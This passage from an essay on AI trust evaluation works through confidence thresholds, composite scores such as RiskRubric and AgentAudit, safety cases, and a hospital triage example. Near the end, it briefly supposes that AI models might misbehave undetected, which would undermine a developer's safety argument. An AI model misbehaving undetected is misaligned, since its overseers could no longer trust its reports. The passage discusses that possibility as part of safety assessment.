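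| Use | Cost of failure compared with gain from success | Confidence needed | Is 78% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the staff newsletter | The same | 50% | Yes |
| Processing interview transcripts without names | 3 times | 75% | Barely |
| Processing recordings of named patients | 9 times | 90% | No |

The same evidence about the company therefore justifies trusting it with the newsletter but not with the recordings. The hospital also doesn't need an exact probability for every decision. It can use the supplier for the newsletter whichever row of the audit table is right, but for the recordings it would need the best auditor in the table.

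Doctors reason about tests in a similar way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Men weigh these harms differently, so Vickers and colleagues took 10% to 40% as a plausible range of thresholds and checked whether their statistical model led to better decisions across that range than giving everyone or no one a biopsy.

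To use the formula, the hospital has to count everyone's losses. If patients would suffer most of the harm from a leak, a hospital that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too low. The formula also uses averages, so it is a poor guide to losses that nobody could recover from.

### The case for a single score

Buyers often want one number because they have many models to compare and little time. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, created its RiskRubric grades after security teams repeatedly said that slow approvals left engineers waiting and turned risk decisions into guesswork. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, argues that RiskRubric's scores from 0 to 100 and grades from A to F have proved useful in procurement. A developer can quickly check whether a model meets a required standard instead of choosing the most popular one.

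The other main attraction of a general trust score is that it makes organisations easy to compare. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) reports on the AIQ Score, which rates organisations from 0 to 200 on how well they govern their use of AI. James Malackowski, chairman of the firm behind it, compares it to a credit rating, but a credit rating concerns one outcome, whether a borrower repays, so later defaults show how good the ratings were. A general trust score can't be checked this way because it isn't tied to any single outcome.

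A 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the European Commission and the OECD describes two camps in the dispute over combining indicators into a single figure. "Aggregators" think a summary figure can capture something real and will get the attention of the media and policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would only publish a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute, but it warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

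### The case against

Karnatak and colleagues argue that people have good grounds to rely on an AI system only if it communicates its limits, lets them inspect and contest its answers, and takes their own knowledge seriously. The system has to meet a minimum standard on each condition, which depends on the stakes. They accept that composite scores can summarise broad performance, but argue that an excellent result on two conditions doesn't compensate for failing the third. They don't say how high the minimums should be, so evaluators would still have to set them.

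In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) try to keep the single score while avoiding this problem. They combine ten scores for an AI agent into a weighted average, with security counting for 8%. An agent that scored zero for security and 100 on everything else would average 92, so they cap the total at 30 if security or either of two other scores is 29.9 or lower. The cap keeps such an agent from getting a high total, but if its security score rose from 29.9 to 30, its total would jump from 30 to 94.4.

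A change in scoring method can also look like a change in the product. RiskRubric's planned weights reduce security from 25% to 20% and replace the vendor's reputation with a measure of whether a system stays within its limits. A model that scores 40 for security and 90 for everything else would rise from 77.5 to 80 without improving. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) recommends that publishers declare and justify their weights in a standard format, which would at least make such a change visible.

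Differences in context are harder to correct by changing the weights in a score. Smith (2024), in *Letting Go of the Numbers*, imagines a colleague who gets good results from a generative AI system on creative work and then uses it to retrieve specific wording, which it does badly. An average score for the two tasks would not accurately describe its performance on either. Benk and colleagues question how the same trust value for a self-driving car could be compared across two cases when failure means a delay in one and a death in the other. For similar reasons, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) proposes a health check with eight dimensions and deliberately gives no total score.

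A single figure can also hide how little evidence there is. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026) scores AI providers on how far the people affected by their systems can shape them, and publishes a range for each score. The low end counts every missing piece of evidence as a zero and the high end counts it as full marks. Mushkani had evidence on only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. Counting only those indicators, OpenAI scored 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20. If the share of indicators with evidence were the same in every part of the index, the ranges would be roughly 0.13 to 0.73 for OpenAI and 0.06 to 0.78 for Anthropic, so either provider could be ahead. For procurement, Mushkani recommends using the low end and setting minimums for each part of the index and for the amount of evidence.

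A buyer has to say yes or no, so somebody must combine the evidence. Critics of combined scores are right that a publisher who doesn't know how a system will be used is badly placed to combine the evidence for that use. A single score is a reasonable way to cut forty models to five, provided that the publisher also releases the separate scores. The buyer, such as a hospital, should make the final choice using its own minimum for each separate score.

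### A statement that others can check

The hospital can record its decision in one sentence that states who may rely on which version of the system, for what task, under what conditions, on what evidence, checked at what assurance level, and until what date or event. Unlike a grade of B, this sentence can prove wrong in identifiable ways.

Every part of the use affects whether reliance is justified. The users matter because a system may respond differently to different people. One part of IatroBench presented the same clinical facts as coming from either a patient or a physician, and the models gave the physician more complete guidance. A test with doctors as the users would therefore overstate how much help patients get.

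Conditions matter because a change in the setting can transform a system's behaviour. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant that answers from a library of reports. It declined 40% to 70% of questions when the library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000. An evaluation of the early version would soon have been out of date. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) suggests giving each score a certificate that states the score's uncertainty and the conditions of measurement, including the kinds of disturbance the testers used.

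The assurance level matters because some audits take far more work than others. An audit at the lowest level proposed by Brundage and colleagues typically lasts a few weeks, while one at the next level takes months and includes staff interviews.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, sets out a way to judge a model for one use at a time. It defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular "context of use". A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, plans and carries out the tests, records any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. According to a summary by DiMe, the risk depends on how much the model contributes relative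 to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The guidance covers evidence about drugs, not hospital software, but the same steps would work for a triage model.

### Safety cases

Engineers have long used a more detailed version of this idea, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

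A safety case breaks a claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. It also needs an explicit assumption that no time passes between these steps. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt part of the argument. For example, staff may have tested the shutdown procedure successfully but might not follow it under commercial pressure.

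The hospital's one-sentence statement gives the conclusion and its limits, while a safety case is the argument that the evidence supports the conclusion. A developer usually writes the safety case to justify releasing a system, so it may be of little help in deciding whether a particular customer should rely on that system.

Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the number of uncertain claims it depends on grows. The seven-day claim rests on seven components, all of which have to hold. If they are independent and each is 90% likely, the whole argument is only 48% likely to hold. To reach 95%, each component needs to be about 99.3% likely, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of a full safety case. The calculation also gives more thorough arguments lower probabilities, because every extra uncertain claim reduces the total. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible figures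 are very hard to obtain, although trying to produce them can improve the argument.

Parts of an argument that share an assumption can fail together. Much of Anthropic's August 2026 argument that misalignment risk was low assumed that its models probably could not misbehave undetected. If they could, a lack of observed misconduct would no longer be reassuring, which would weaken several parts of the argument at once.

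Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, raise a different objection, that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Greenblatt, a critic from within AI safety, thinks safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development.

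That reply is a good defence of safety cases in general, but it doesn't help a hospital whose supplier started writing one a month before release. Outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, would help more.

### The triage model

Suppose the hospital wants nurses to use the supplier's model to draft triage notes. It needs to know that the model rarely omits critical facts and that the supplier will handle patients' data properly.

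The hospital can test for omissions itself. It checks drafts of 20,000 stored interviews against the recordings and finds nine critical omissions, so it can be 95% confident that the rate is below its limit of 1 in 1,000.

Data handling is harder because the hospital is only 78% confident in the supplier's claim, which is too low for recordings of named patients. The hospital therefore transcribes the interviews on its own computers and removes the names before sending anything. That lowers the required confidence to 75%. It also has to run the omissions test on these transcripts, because the transcription software might leave out a mention of an allergy before the transcript reaches the model.

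The hospital's confidence of 78% is only just above the 75% threshold, so the decision could easily change if the auditor is worse than the hospital assumed. The hospital asks for one more check, in which a technician searches the supplier's servers for files it should have deleted. Suppose the supplier would pass this check 95% of the time if its claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, whatever the auditor found. A pass would raise the hospital's confidence to 89%, which is still just short of the threshold for the full recordings. Even if the auditor passes 60% of companies whose claims are false, the result would be 81%, which is enough for transcripts without names.

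| Part of the statement | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Who may rely | Trained nurses in the emergency department |
| On what | The tested version of the model, with the hospital's current instructions |
| For which task | Drafting triage notes, but not deciding how urgent a case is |
| Under which conditions | No interpreter, names removed before transcripts leave the hospital, and a nurse reads and signs each note |
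| On what evidence | Nine critical omissions in 20,000 drafts, a pass from the auditor, and a search for deleted files |
| At which assurance level | The hospital tested omissions itself. The audit of data handling was at the lowest level |
| Until when | Six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or daily checks find five critical omissions |

The daily checks compare ten signed notes with the recordings, which adds up to about 1,800 notes in six months. If the model's omission rate were exactly at the hospital's limit, there would be about a 4% chance of five or more omissions in that sample, so five would be a good reason to stop early. The hospital still depends on the supplier to say when it changes the model, and the contract should require the supplier to do so.

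Suppliers could abuse this form of statement by choosing conditions so narrow that hardly any real work meets them. The hospital should therefore record what share of its patients the statement covers. This statement would cover 95% of patients in a hospital where 5% need an interpreter, but only 60% where 40% do.
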